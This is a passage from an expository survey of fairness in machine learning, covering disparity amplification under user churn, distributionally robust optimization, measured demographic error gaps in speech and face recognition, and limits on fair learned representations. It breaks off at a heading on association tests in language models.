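People who get bad results from a service may leave, and if the service retrains on its users' data, it then has less data from people like them. Hashimoto and colleagues model this in rounds. In each round, the fraction of a group that stays depends on the group's loss, and a fixed number of new users arrive.

Suppose a dictation service has 900 majority users and 100 minority users, with the losses above, and the fraction of each group that leaves every month equals that group's loss. After one month, 855 majority and 60 minority users remain. If 45 and 5 new users join, the totals become 900 and 65, and the minority's share drops from 10% to 6.7%. When the developer retrains on data with this smaller minority share, the minority's loss tends to rise, and more of its members leave. Even without retraining, at a constant loss of 0.40, the minority would shrink and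 level off at about 12 users, or 1.4% of the total.

The loop can also start when the groups are equal. In the simplest case that Hashimoto and colleagues analyse, each user's value is −1 in one group and 1 in the other. The model is a single number θ, and a user's loss is the squared distance between θ and their value. Training sets θ to the average value. If the groups are the same size, θ is 0 and every user's loss is 1, which is fair and stays that way unless something disturbs it.

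To find out whether it survives a disturbance, they derive a condition for K groups of equal size and equal risk. The fair point is unstable if

ρ > K × (1 − ν) / (−ν′).

Here ν is the fraction of users who stay, ν′ is how fast that fraction changes as loss rises, and ρ measures how strongly a small shift in the groups' shares changes their losses. ρ is the largest eigenvalue of a matrix built from the slopes of the groups' losses and the curvature of the average loss. In the example, the slopes at θ = 0 are 2 and −2 and the curvature is 2, so ρ = (4 + 4)/2 = 4. If the fraction who stay is e^−loss, the right-hand side is 2(e − 1), or about 3.4. This is less than ρ, so the fair point is unstable.

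Suppose each group normally has 1,000 users, but by chance one has 1,010 and the other 990. Retraining moves θ to 0.01, slightly towards the larger group, whose loss falls to 0.98 while the other's rises to 1.02. After departures and new arrivals, the groups have about 1,011 and 989 users. The imbalance grows by roughly 10% a round, and θ ends up approaching the larger group's value. That group's loss goes to 0 and the average loss improves, but the smaller group's loss goes to 4, at which point only 2% of its users stay from one round to the next.

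This depends on how users react to loss. If they were quicker to leave, with a fraction e^(−2 × loss) staying, the right-hand side would be about 6.4 and the fair point would be stable. Most users in any round would then be new arrivals, who come in equal numbers from both groups. If the loss were absolute instead of squared distance, no retention pattern would make the fair point stable, because the best θ jumps to the larger group as soon as that group has one extra member.

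Liang and Wassink (2026), in *This Wasn't Made for Me*, surveyed 215 speakers of under-represented dialects in four parts of the United States. When speech recognition failed, 82.8% said they repeated themselves and 49.8% said they stopped using the technology. All participants described themselves as regular users of voice technology, so many of those who said they stopped had probably given up on a task or product rather than on the technology altogether. The sample was not random and included no speakers of mainstream dialects for comparison. The survey supports the idea that errors drive people away, but it does not measure how steeply retention falls.

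The survey also suggests factors that the model leaves out. Three-quarters of participants were willing to provide voice samples, which would give developers data that doesn't depend on who keeps using the product. Some people keep using it but change how they talk, such as one participant who described using a "white voice" for Siri. A developer who retrains on that person's recordings learns little about their ordinary speech.

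### Training for the worst case without knowing the groups

If developers knew each user's group, they could train the model to reduce the highest group loss directly. Hashimoto and colleagues propose distributionally robust optimization (DRO) for cases where developers don't know the groups. DRO trains the model to minimise a weighted average of its losses on the training examples, with the weights chosen to make that average as high as possible.

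Without a limit, the opponent would put all the weight on the single worst example. The limit is a radius r, the largest chi-squared divergence allowed between the new weights and the old ones. This divergence is the average of (new weight / old weight − 1)² over the original data.

The method protects a minority because the opponent can put all the weight on that group. Doing this for group k multiplies the weight of any example by at most 1/α_k, so for a minority the divergence is at most (1/α_k − 1)². If r is at least that large, the opponent can choose group k, so the inflated average can't be lower than R_k. To set r, a developer only has to guess the share of the smallest group that needs protection. For a 10% group, the radius is (10 − 1)² = 81. This is larger than necessary if the groups do not overlap, because the actual divergence is then 0.1 × 81 + 0.9 × 1 = 9.

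In practice, the developer picks a threshold, ignores every example whose loss is below it, and minimises the average squared amount by which the remaining losses exceed the threshold. This requires only a small change to ordinary training.

The guarantee's usefulness depends on how losses vary within groups. If everyone in the majority has a loss of 0.05 and everyone in the minority has a loss of 0.40, the opponent's best choice is to put all the weight on the minority, and the bound is exactly 0.40. Suppose instead that the loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, with error rates of 5% and 40%. Mistakes then make up 8.5% of the examples, and a radius of 81 is more than enough to put all the weight on them. The bound becomes 1, which is uninformative because no error rate can exceed 100%. More than half of the mistakes also belong to the majority, so much of the extra training effort goes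 to people outside the group that needs it. Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledge this problem, which is worst when a group that does well on average contains a badly served fraction about as large as the smallest group.

They also prove that if every group's loss stays low enough in each round, no group's share of users will fall below a chosen minimum. For example, suppose the fraction of a group's users who leave each round equals its loss, and no group keeps more than 95% of its users. A group that supplies 20% of new users and starts above 10% of all users will then stay above 10% if its loss is at most 0.10. They concede that the general condition would be hard for a developer to verify.

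### The simulation and the autocomplete study

Hashimoto and colleagues first tested DRO on artificial data. The model had to sort members of two equally large groups into two classes. One boundary worked well for both groups, but the best boundary for either group alone was no better than chance for the other. With standard training, random fluctuations caused one group's accuracy to fall rapidly after about 300 rounds in most runs. DRO kept accuracy for the worse-off group around 80%, and at 75% even when that group made up only 1% of the data.

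The second test had people use text autocomplete systems. The researchers trained simple next-word predictors on 366,361 tweets, which an earlier study had sorted by estimated dialect into African-American English and Standard American English. They varied the share of African-American English from 10% to 90% and trained a predictor both ways at each share, which gave ten systems. They then collected 1,000 responses from online workers, each of whom retyped ten tweets in one of the dialects with help from one system, then said whether they would use it for their own writing.

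The researchers simulated the long-run dynamics from survey answers, which they used to estimate satisfaction and retention at each mix of dialects. They did not track whether real users left the service over several months. In the simulation, DRO raised the minority's median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and its retention rate from 0.7 to 0.85, but left the majority slightly worse off.

These results are encouraging but indirect. The researchers measured retention by asking workers what they intended to do. They also assigned the dialects, so a worker retyping African-American English may not have spoken it. The satisfaction score measured how happy workers were with the whole paid task, and a separate question about the autocomplete suggestions served only as a quality check. Oddly, the minority ended up more satisfied than the majority. Workers' comments suggest that they valued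 help with slang more than help with common words, so the loss that the system minimised did not quite match what its users cared about.

Hashimoto and colleagues say their method, distributionally robust optimization (DRO), is unsuitable for high-stakes decisions such as loans, criminal justice and admissions. It gives more weight to examples with high loss, which need not belong to a group that has suffered discrimination. Mislabelled data and data planted by an attacker also have high loss, so DRO gives them more weight too, whereas statisticians usually make a model robust by giving such outliers less. Hashimoto and colleagues wrote that it was an open question whether an algorithm could protect unknown minorities and resist bad data at the same time.

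### What later work changed

One later approach, group DRO, assumes that developers know the groups and repeatedly shifts weight to the group with the highest loss. This avoids confusing a minority with scattered hard cases, but it works only if a higher loss means worse service. *CTC-DRO* (Bartelds, Nandi and colleagues, 2025) shows how this can fail in speech recognition across languages, where the usual training loss grows with the length of a recording. Spanish had a high loss because many of its recordings were long, so group DRO gave it extra weight even though it was among the best-recognised languages. In seven of 14 settings, the worst-recognised language did worse under group DRO than under standard training.

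Their alternative compares batches of equal duration and prevents any single language from taking nearly all the weight. It cut the error for the worst-performing language in every setting, by up to 47.1%, and usually lowered the average error too. Large gaps between languages remained, including when each language had exactly one hour of training data. Rarity could still be a cause, because the models had already learned from more than 400,000 hours of other speech, in which some languages may have been much rarer than others.

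*Towards Harmless Rawlsian Fairness Regardless of Demographic Prior* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that doesn't need even a guess at the smallest group's size. Among models whose average loss is about as low as possible, the method looks for the one whose losses vary least from person to person. If everyone has the same loss, every group has the same average loss. The method reduced gaps between groups when the model predicted a quantity, but usually not when it sorted people into classes. Classification accuracy depends only on whether each answer is right, so evening out the losses may leave the same people with wrong answers.

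### Error gaps in recent systems

Speech recognition has some of the clearest measurements. The standard metric, word error rate, is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. In 2020 Koenecke and colleagues reported average rates of 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers across five commercial systems, a finding that *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) includes in its analysis of 1,901 AI incidents. The gap was just as large when both groups said identical phrases, so different vocabulary could not explain it. Pronunciation probably matters, since *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (Scott, Liang and colleagues, 2025) linked errors in four systems from 2022 to how people pronounce particular vowels, such as whether they distinguish "cot" from "caught", though the study had only 16 speakers.

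Newer models make far fewer mistakes, but the gap remains. In *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026) tested nine downloadable models on about 26,000 recordings of Americans reading the same set of sentences. All nine had their highest error rate for Black speakers. The error rates for four of the models are shown below, in per cent.

| Model | White | Black | Asian | Black minus White | Black ÷ White |
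|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec2-large | 26.3 | 41.6 | 28.7 | 15.3 | 1.6 |
| Whisper-large-v3 | 9.4 | 10.2 | 3.3 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Granite-Speech-8B | 7.6 | 12.1 | 6.1 | 4.5 | 1.6 |
| Qwen3-ASR-1.7B | 2.8 | 8.5 | 2.8 | 5.7 | 3.0 |

The models' ranking depends on the measure. Qwen3-ASR-1.7B has the largest ratio of the four between Black and white speakers' error rates, but its error rate for Black speakers is lower than that of any of the other eight models. It is the best choice by Hashimoto and colleagues' standard, the loss of the worst-off group. The oldest model, wav2vec2-large, looks fairly equal by ratio only because it transcribes everyone badly. Ginjala and colleagues sensibly recommend reporting each group's error rate along with the ratio.

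Rarity in the training data does not obviously explain these figures. OpenAI's Whisper-large-v3 does much worse on white speakers than on Asian speakers, which seems inconsistent with the idea that a model always works best for the largest group. The study did not measure how much speech from each group went into training, so it cannot establish why the error rates differ. Some failures seem to come from the way a model generates text. On Indian-accented English in a second dataset, Whisper-large-v3 has an error rate of 19.0%, higher than the 17.6% of a version about a sixth of its size. Half of the larger model's errors are added words, often phrases repeated in a loop. In one case it transcribed "grow sea monkeys" as "go and see what happens".

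Gaps between men and women are less consistent. The five newest models that Ginjala and colleagues tested made 1.5 to 2.4 times as many errors for men as for women on the shared sentences, but almost the same number for both on the second dataset. *Evaluating Bias in Phoneme-Based Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2026), which tested models that transcribe sounds instead of words, found little systematic difference by gender but higher error for Latino speakers.

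Face recognition shows similar disparities. *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026) reports that they persist in the latest tests by NIST, the US standards agency, of software that checks whether two photographs show the same person. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) tested the software that UK police use to search custody photographs for an unknown person. The software gives each possible match a similarity score and can discard those below a threshold. When the person was not in the database, a threshold of 0.8 produced a false match in 0.04% of searches for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. Among Black people, the rate was 0.4% for men and 9.9% for women.

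The test database held about 30,000 pictures for each combination of three ethnic groups and two genders, so scarcity there can't explain the differences in error between groups, though scarcity in the software's training data might. At a threshold of 0.9, the software made no false matches. But it found the right person in only 91.9% of searches for people who were in the database, compared with almost 100% with no threshold. The rate was lower for Black people (87%) than for white (91%) or Asian people (98%).

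### When an error is the outcome

An error in a dictated message is a bad outcome for the user even if no later decision depends on the text. A gap in word error rates between groups is therefore itself an outcome disparity, although the harm depends on which words are wrong and how easily the user can fix them. Liang and Wassink's participants also describe slowing down, speaking louder and blaming themselves, and one said, "I feel inadequate speaking my own first language."

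In the voucher agency, by contrast, an error in the score affects an applicant only if it changes the decision. Suppose an applicant's true risk of homelessness is 0.9 and the model puts it at 0.7. With a cut-off of 0.5, they get the voucher anyway. If the model wrongly rejects ten people in group B and wrongly accepts ten others in the same group, the errors don't change the group's selection rate, even though ten people in need go without help. A transcript can be either a service to the speaker or an input to a decision about them. Mistakes that annoy someone dictating a shopping list could keep them from getting a job if an employer scores a transcript of their interview.

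Errors in police face searches affect outcomes less directly. The risk from a false match falls on people in the database who resemble the person in the submitted picture. The National Physical Laboratory points out that a false match does not directly affect the person in the picture. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the test says that police make about 25,000 searches a month. It says that a trained operator and an investigating officer must both review any match, and that officers must look for other evidence before acting. It also says that the government has bought a replacement algorithm that can run at settings with no significant demographic variation.

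Those safeguards depend on how people use the software. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* (Wilding and Boffey) reports that forces successfully pressed to use the system after complaining that a more accurate version gave them fewer potential suspects. Police in Jacksonville, Florida, treated possible matches as sufficient grounds for arrest instead of as leads to investigate, and arrested the wrong people, according to *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* (McConvey, 2026). To work out how much the software contributes to any racial gap in wrongful arrests, researchers would need to know how often officers discard false matches for each group.

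## Distance between groups in a learned representation and the limit it sets on decisions

Group separation is the statistical distance between the distributions of two groups' vectors in Z. Researchers can measure it without knowing which of the model's predictions are right, and before anyone uses the vectors to make a decision. If the two distributions are nearly the same, no rule that relies on the vectors alone can select the groups at very different rates. If the distributions are far apart, the rates may differ widely or be equal.

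### Total variation distance

Let P_A be the distribution of Z in group A and P_B its distribution in group B. Pick any set E of possible vectors and compare the share of each group whose vectors fall in E. The total variation distance is the largest difference that any choice of E can produce:

TV = max over E of |P_A(E) − P_B(E)|.

It is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when no vector occurs in both groups.

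In the voucher example, each of the five form items had an answer given by 70% of group B and 30% of group A. One item alone gives a distance of 0.4. For all five together, the best E contains everyone who gave at least three of the answers more common in B. This set includes 84% of group B and 16% of group A, so the distance is 0.67.

The limit on decisions has a two-line proof. A classifier that reads only Z selects the people whose vectors fall in some set E, so its selection rates are P_A(E) and P_B(E). TV is the largest difference for any set, so

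|selection rate of A − selection rate of B| ≤ TV.

A classifier that decides partly at random obeys the same limit, because it amounts to a random choice among such sets. The limit can also be reached. An agency that wanted to favour group B could give vouchers to everyone in the set E with the largest gap, which would select 84% of group B and 16% of the other group. No use of the five items could produce a larger gap.

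*Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (Zhao and Gordon, 2019) derives the limit from the more general fact that processing data cannot make two distributions easier to tell apart. The distance between groups therefore cannot grow at any step in the chain X → Z → score → H. This holds only if each stage depends on group membership solely through the stage before it. If an official sees the applicant's name as well as the score, the distance in Z no longer limits the decision. It never limits the outcome Y, because landlords do not act on Z.

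### Probes as measures of distance

A probe's balanced accuracy is the average of two shares: the members of A it identifies correctly and the members of B it identifies correctly. If a probe guesses "B" for every vector in a set E and "A" for the rest, its balanced accuracy is

½ × [P_B(E) + 1 − P_A(E)] = ½ + ½ × [P_B(E) − P_A(E)].

The best E makes the last bracket equal to TV, so the best probe has a balanced accuracy of (1 + TV)/2. Shen, Wong and Kankanhalli (2021), in *Fair Representation*, use this equivalence to justify defining a fair representation by total variation.

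A probe with a balanced accuracy of 0.90 therefore shows that the distance is at least 0.80, and a better probe might show that it is larger. Researchers have to test the probe on people it was not trained on, and the result will still have sampling error. With 200 test subjects in each group, the true accuracy could be 0.87 when the measured value is 0.90, which would show only that the distance is at least 0.74.

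A probe's failure to predict group membership guarantees that the distance is small only if no other probe could do better. Suppose Z contains two yes-or-no entries that always match in group A and always differ in group B, and the four combinations are equally common. Neither entry alone helps predict the group, and logistic regression, the usual linear probe, gives everyone a 50% chance of belonging to either group. But a probe that checks whether the entries match is right every time, so the distance is 1. *Impossibility results for fair representations* (Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues, 2021) uses a similar pair of features to show that each can be harmless alone while the two together allow complete discrimination.

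Ordinary accuracy is a poor substitute for balanced accuracy when one group is larger. Madras, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations*, trained a model on medical records to hide whether patients were older or younger than 70. Always guessing the larger age group would be right about 74% of the time. A probe predicting age group from the model's representation was right 76.1% of the time, compared with 78.7% when the model had no fairness training. Although 76.1% is close to the 74% baseline, it is compatible with very different distances between the groups. A probe could reach it by identifying 8% of the smaller group and never misclassifying the larger one, which shows a distance of at least 0.08, or by identifying everyone in the smaller group and misclassifying 32% of the larger one, which shows a distance of at least 0.68.

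### What other measures miss

Total variation is hard to estimate directly. When Z has hundreds of continuous entries, no two people in a sample have exactly the same vector, so counting exact matches shows no overlap between any two groups. Shen and colleagues point out that total variation also provides no useful gradient for training when the groups' vectors do not overlap, because moving the vectors slightly leaves the distance at 1. Researchers often use other measures instead, but each can be low while the total variation distance is high.

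Mutual information is the average number of bits that Z provides about group membership. It is zero exactly when the total variation distance is zero, but it also depends on the relative sizes of the groups. If group B makes up 1% of applicants, Z could identify every member of the group and the mutual information would still be only 0.08 bits, compared with 1 bit for two equal groups. Even with equal groups, an entry that is "yes" for 56% of one group and 44% of the other provides only about a hundredth of a bit, yet allows a 12-point gap in selection rates.

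Wasserstein distance, also called earth mover's distance, is the average distance one group's vectors would have to move to match the other's. Unlike total variation, it depends on how far apart the vectors are. If everyone in group A has a Z of 0.500 and everyone in group B has 0.501, the Wasserstein distance is only 0.001, but a cut-off between the two values selects all of one group and none of the other. Multiplying every Z by 1,000 would raise the Wasserstein distance to 1 without changing what a classifier can do.

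A small Wasserstein distance between two groups limits the gap in their selection rates if decisions change gradually. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) starts from a measure, between 0 and 1, of how different two people are for the task at hand. It requires that the chances of a favourable decision for two people at distance d differ by at most d. If each member of A is paired with a member of B, and the people in each pair are 0.05 apart on average, their chances differ by at most 5 percentage points on average, so the groups' selection rates differ by at most 5 points too. Dwork and colleagues show that the requirement guarantees approximate parity if and only if the Earthmover (Wasserstein) distance between the groups is small. They acknowledge that justifying the measure is one of the hardest parts of their approach, and suggest that a regulator or civil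 rights organisation might supply it. The distance between two learned vectors is not a substitute, because training produces it without any such justification, and a sharp cut-off on Z violates the requirement in any case.

Linear separability, the accuracy of the best flat boundary between the groups, misses patterns like the matching entries above, but it is still the right measure if the decision rule is itself a flat boundary. The two-line proof works for any family of rules. For linear classifiers, the largest possible gap is the largest difference between the shares of each group on one side of a flat boundary, which the best linear probe measures. This limit no longer holds if someone later applies a more flexible classifier to the same vectors.

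Maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, compares the groups' averages on a large family of smooth functions of Z. Shen and colleagues train with it because it is quick to compute and, with a suitable family, is zero only when the distributions match. Small nonzero values are harder to interpret. In Madras and colleagues' medical experiment, one comparison model had an MMD about 1/300 that of the model with no fairness training, yet a probe predicted patients' age group from either model's representation with 78.7% accuracy.

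### Three cases

A classifier can select two groups at the same rate even when a probe can perfectly predict group membership from the representation Z. Suppose Z contains a merit score and a bit that records group membership, and merit has the same distribution in both groups. A probe that reads the bit is always right, so the distance between the groups is 1 and the upper limit on the selection gap is 100 percentage points. But a classifier that selects everyone above a certain merit score does not use the bit, so it selects both groups at the same rate.

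The ceiling describes what a hostile user of Z could do. Lechner and colleagues distinguish this user from one who only wants accurate predictions and has no reason to use the bit if merit already determines the right answer. They prove that adding a feature to Z never lowers the hostile user's ceiling, but can make the accurate user's decisions more or less equal, depending on the other features. A feature that corrects mistakes only about group B narrows the gap if B had more mistakes to begin with, and creates one if the groups had the same number. To find out which kind of user a model resembles, researchers have to change the information inside the model and see whether its output changes, as steering experiments do.

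Even a small distance between groups allows a large ratio between their selection rates when few people are selected. Suppose the distance is 0.05 and the agency has few vouchers. It could select 6% of group A and 1% of group B, because the distance limits only the difference between the two rates. The ratio would be one sixth, far below four-fifths. This can happen if some region of Z contains 6% of A and 1% of B, even if the rest of the two distributions have the same shape. If the agency selected 50% of group A instead, the same distance would guarantee that it selected at least 45% of group B, a ratio of at least 0.9. To guarantee four-fifths, the distance must be no more than a fifth of the higher selection rate, which is 0.10 when that rate is 50% but only 0.012 when it is 6%. A developer who reports a small distance must therefore also report the expected selection rate to show that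 the decision will meet the four-fifths rule.

**Equal selection with unequal errors.** Suppose each group has 100 people, half of whom are in need. Z is a single bit that equals 1 for half of each group, and the agency gives vouchers to everyone with a 1. The distance between the groups is zero, so demographic parity is guaranteed. In group A, the bit is based mostly on eviction notices, which track need well, and 45 of the 50 people with a 1 are in need. In group B, these notices are a poor guide to need, and only 25 of the 50 people with a 1 are in need.

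| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 50% | 50% |
| People in need who get a voucher | 90% | 50% |
| People not in need who get a voucher | 10% | 50% |
| Wrong decisions | 10% | 50% |

In the extreme case, a 1 would mean need in group A and no need in group B, and the agency would be right about everyone in A and wrong about everyone in B. Shen and colleagues call it a common misunderstanding that a representation with no group information makes predictions fair by every definition. A representation that carries no information about group in the population as a whole can still carry it among people in need.

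### Training a representation to hide the group

*Learning Fair Representations* (Zemel, Wu and colleagues, 2013) proposed training a model to keep as much information about people as possible except which group they belong to. Under this plan, a trusted party converts people's data into the learned representation, Z, and a vendor, such as a lender, builds its own classifier on Z without seeing the original data.

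Their model learns a set of prototypes, which are points in the same space as the data and can be pictured as imaginary applicants. It assigns each real applicant to every prototype with a probability that is higher the more alike the two are. Training adjusts the prototypes to reduce a weighted sum of three penalties: the difference between the groups' average probabilities for each prototype, the error in reconstructing the data from the prototypes, and the error in predicting the target. The weights determine how much accuracy the developer gives up to make the groups more alike.

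Zemel and colleagues tested this on the Adult dataset of 1994 US census records, where the task is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. The average probability of each prototype differed by at most 0.0027 between men and women. When they reused the representation to predict age, which it had not been trained to do, the gap between men's and women's predictions was more than 97% smaller than with the raw data, while accuracy was less than 7% lower.

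The guarantee behind these figures covers only averages, so it is weaker than a limit on total variation. If the groups have the same average probability for every prototype, any score that is a weighted sum of those probabilities also has the same average in both groups, but the share of people above a cut-off may differ. Suppose everyone in group A has a score of 0.5, while half of group B has 0.2 and half has 0.8. Both groups average 0.5, but a cut-off of 0.6 selects nobody from A and half of B. The figure of 0.0027 would limit the difference in selection rates if the vendor saw only one prototype drawn at random for each person. With ten prototypes, the total variation distance between the groups would then be at most 0.0135. That limit does not apply to the age experiment, because the classifier received the full list of probabilities.

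Madras and colleagues replaced the fixed penalty with an opponent. An encoder turns each person's data into Z, a classifier predicts the target from Z, and an adversary tries to guess the group from Z. Training alternates between them. First the encoder and classifier change so as to predict better and make the adversary's job harder, and then the adversary improves its guesses. The adversary's score for demographic parity is

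(share of A guessed right) + (share of B guessed right) − 1,

which is at most TV and reaches it when the adversary is the best possible. Each group counts equally, however small it is. Earlier adversarial methods used a standard loss averaged over everyone, and on unbalanced data that can steer the adversary towards guesses that do not reveal the distance.

They prove that the best possible adversary's score is at least as large as the selection-rate gap of any classifier built on Z. This holds because, if the classifier selects A more often than B, an adversary can guess "A" for everyone the classifier selects and "B" for everyone else. That adversary's score is the selection rate of A plus the rejection rate of B minus 1, which equals the gap, and the best adversary scores at least as high.

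In practice the adversary is a neural network of limited size, trained for a limited time, and nobody knows whether a better one exists. If it is too weak, its low score understates the possible unfairness, as Madras and colleagues acknowledge. A vendor with more data or a larger model could find differences that the adversary missed, so an auditor should train new probes on the finished representation, preferably of several kinds, rather than rely on the adversary's score.

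Their experiments support the method but don't show that it removes the problem. They trained an encoder on the medical records and then, without any further fairness training, used it to predict ten kinds of insurance claim. For each kind, they added the difference between age groups in false positive rates to the difference in false negative rates. The adversarial encoder gave the smallest total of five methods for seven of the ten claims, but its totals ranged from 0.02 to 0.44. Letting the adversary see Z also mattered, because an adversary that saw only the classifier's predictions and the true answers did only about as well on new tasks as an ordinary fairness penalty.

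Later methods give explicit guarantees that depend on their assumptions. Shen and colleagues measure two distances in Z, one between the groups and one between people who do and do not have the target attribute. If the first is small and the second is large, they can calculate upper limits on seven fairness measures, including differences in true positive and false positive rates. This rules out the voucher case above, in which Z contained no group information but predicted need poorly in group B. The limits all held in their experiments, but their reliability depends on how accurately the two distances are estimated.

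In *Information-Theoretic Fairness with A Bounded Statistical Parity Constraint*, Zamani, Changizi and colleagues (2025) let the designer choose the maximum number of bits that the representation may reveal about the group, and maximise what it reveals about the task. They build the representation by adding carefully chosen randomness and prove upper and lower limits on how much it can reveal about the task. Their method assumes that the designer knows the exact probabilities linking the data, the group and the task. The representation may also depend on the task's true answer, which an agency deciding on a new applicant does not have.

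Some work relaxes the usual requirement that the representation Z carry zero bits of information about group membership, because meeting it can leave nothing useful in Z. Suppose the only recorded fact is whether someone lives in the east or west district, the two groups are equally large, and 70% of easterners but 30% of westerners belong to group B. Let q be the probability that someone with a given Z lives in the east. That person belongs to B with probability 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q), which is 0.5 only when q is 0.5. So any Z computed from district that reveals nothing about the group also reveals nothing about district. Richer data usually leaves more room, because many different combinations of recorded facts can correspond to the same probability of belonging to B.

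### The cost in errors

Zhao and Gordon prove that under demographic parity, two groups' error rates must add up to at least the difference in their base rates, meaning the proportion of each group that has the target attribute. If the base rates differ, no training method can satisfy demographic parity without making errors.

Suppose 60% of group A and 40% of group B are in need, and the agency selects the same share s of each. A group's selection rate equals its base rate, plus the share of people wrongly selected, minus the share wrongly rejected. The error rate is therefore at least as large as the difference between the selection rate and the base rate. Adding the two groups gives

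error in A + error in B ≥ |0.6 − s| + |0.4 − s| ≥ 0.2.

If the agency selects 50% of each group, at least 10% of the decisions in each are wrong. If it selects 60% of each, it could be right about everyone in A but must be wrong about at least 20% of B. At least one group always has an error rate of 10% or more, although the average error across both groups can still be low if that group is small.

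When parity is only approximate, the two groups' error rates must sum to at least the base-rate difference minus the selection-rate difference. Since the selection-rate difference cannot exceed the total variation distance (TV) between the groups in Z, the sum is also at least the base-rate difference minus TV. An error here means any decision that disagrees with the recorded target, so if the records misstate one group's need, some decisions counted as errors could be correct.

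Zhao and Gordon tested the adversarial approach on the Adult data, where 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women have high incomes, a difference of 0.197. The first column below shows the weight placed on defeating the adversary during training. The lower bound follows from the base rates and the measured gap.

| Weight | Selection-rate gap | Lower bound on summed errors | Actual summed errors | Difference in errors |
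|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.189 | 0.008 | 0.275 | 0.115 |
| 1 | 0.113 | 0.084 | 0.286 | 0.106 |
| 5 | 0.032 | 0.165 | 0.295 | 0.106 |
| 50 | 0.028 | 0.169 | 0.360 | 0.112 |

Raising the weight from 0 to 5 removed most of the gap and added only 0.020 to the summed errors, although the lower bound rose by 0.157. The model was already making so many mistakes that it could equalise its selection rates mostly by changing which mistakes it made, rather than by making more. The bound constrains a nearly perfect predictor most. Raising the weight from 5 to 50 added another 0.065 to the errors and barely changed the gap. This increase in errors looks like a failure of training rather than something unavoidable.

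The last column bears on Zhao and Gordon's positive result. They prove that the difference between the groups' error rates is at most the sum of three terms:

- the errors that the best possible rule for each group would still make, added together
- the total variation distance between the groups
- how often the two groups' best rules disagree.

Bringing the groups together in Z guarantees similar error rates if each group's best rule is nearly perfect and the two rules are nearly the same, but it may not otherwise. In the extreme voucher case, where a 1 means need in one group and no need in the other, the first two terms are zero but the rules always disagree, so the limit is 1 and the error rates can differ completely. Hiding the group can also increase the first term, because even the best rule may make more mistakes when Z contains less information. On the Adult data, the selection-rate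 gap fell by 85% while the difference in error rates hardly changed.

When the group and the target are closely tied, removing all information about the group can also remove all information about the target. Li, Khayatkhoei and colleagues (2023), in *Information-Theoretic Bounds on The Removal of Attribute-Specific Bias From Neural Networks*, prove that the information in Z about the target is at most the information in Z about the group plus the uncertainty about the target that remains once the group is known. If the group determines the target, that uncertainty is zero, so a Z with no information about the group has none about the target. They tested six removal methods on photographs of faces in which every blond person was a woman and everyone else was a man. None removed a meaningful amount of information about sex. On a balanced test set, the methods identified blond hair 63% to 67%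 of the time, compared with 66% for a model trained without them.

One way to avoid the conflict is to give up parity and align the groups' representations separately among people who have the target attribute and among those who do not. Zhao and colleagues do this with two adversaries, one for each set of people. If both alignments are perfect, every classifier built on Z satisfies equalized odds, and the lower bound on errors falls to zero. The agency could then select more people from the group with greater need. The training data must contain the correct target for each person, so the guarantee holds only for the task the designer has in mind.

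### One representation for many tasks

Zemel and colleagues hoped that a trusted party could create a fair representation once and let vendors use it for any purpose. Lechner and colleagues prove that no useful representation can guarantee fairness for every purpose.

Their argument about demographic parity starts with any classifier that selects some people and rejects others. Except in trivial cases, it selects some members of one group and rejects some members of the other. In a population made up only of those people, the classifier selects all of one group and none of the other, whatever its selection rates were in the population for which the designer built Z.

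Real changes are less extreme but can still matter. Suppose Z is a single bit that is 1 for 40% of each group across the city, so the distance between the groups is zero. At one branch office, the bit is 1 for 60% of group A's applicants and 30% of group B's. The distance there is 0.3, and a classifier based on the bit has a 30-point gap in acceptance rates. Lechner and colleagues describe a bank branch with 80 loan applicants from one group and 37 from the other, when the designer's data had twice as many people from the second group as from the first. The guarantee breaks when the mix of applicants within a group changes, not when only the group sizes change, because total variation compares shares within each group.

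For equalized odds, the problem arises even if the population never changes. Suppose a representation Z allows perfect predictions of both who needs a voucher and who would benefit from job training. In group A, 60% of people need a voucher, compared with 40% in group B. In both groups, half would benefit from training, regardless of whether they need a voucher. A hostile user could offer training to everyone who needs a voucher. Among people who would benefit from training, 60% of group A and 40% of group B would then get it, which violates equalized odds by 20 points. Lechner and colleagues prove that if the groups' base rates differ in at least one of any two different tasks, no representation can allow perfect accuracy on both while ensuring that every classifier built on it satisfies equalized odds for both tasks.

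These results do not rule out a fair representation for one known task and population. Lechner and colleagues accept that demographic parity is achievable when the designer knows the distribution of the people who will be judged. Equalized odds is guaranteed if Z contains only the correct answer to the task. Everyone in need has the same Z, and so does everyone not in need, so no classifier using Z can treat the groups differently within either set. Such a Z would require a perfect predictor and would be useless for most other tasks, but it shows that the impossibility comes from using one representation for several purposes.

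Shen and colleagues describe their guarantees as a complement to the impossibility results, since the guarantees cover unknown tasks as long as the population stays the same and Z predicts the target well. They argue that little is lost when Z predicts a target badly, because people are unlikely to deploy an inaccurate classifier, but this seems too optimistic. In the third voucher case, the agency's decisions were right for only half of group B, but they were right for 70% of applicants overall, which might well be good enough for deployment.

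## Association tests in language models and whether they predict biased behaviour

An association test measures how strongly a language model links a group with a trait, such as women with family or men with science. It uses words about a group, whereas group separation concerns the vectors a model computes for the group's members. The gap between groups' selection rates cannot exceed the total variation distance between the groups, but no similar theorem connects an association score to a decision. Researchers therefore have to test whether the scores predict decisions, and their experiments have given conflicting results.

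### The Word Embedding Association Test

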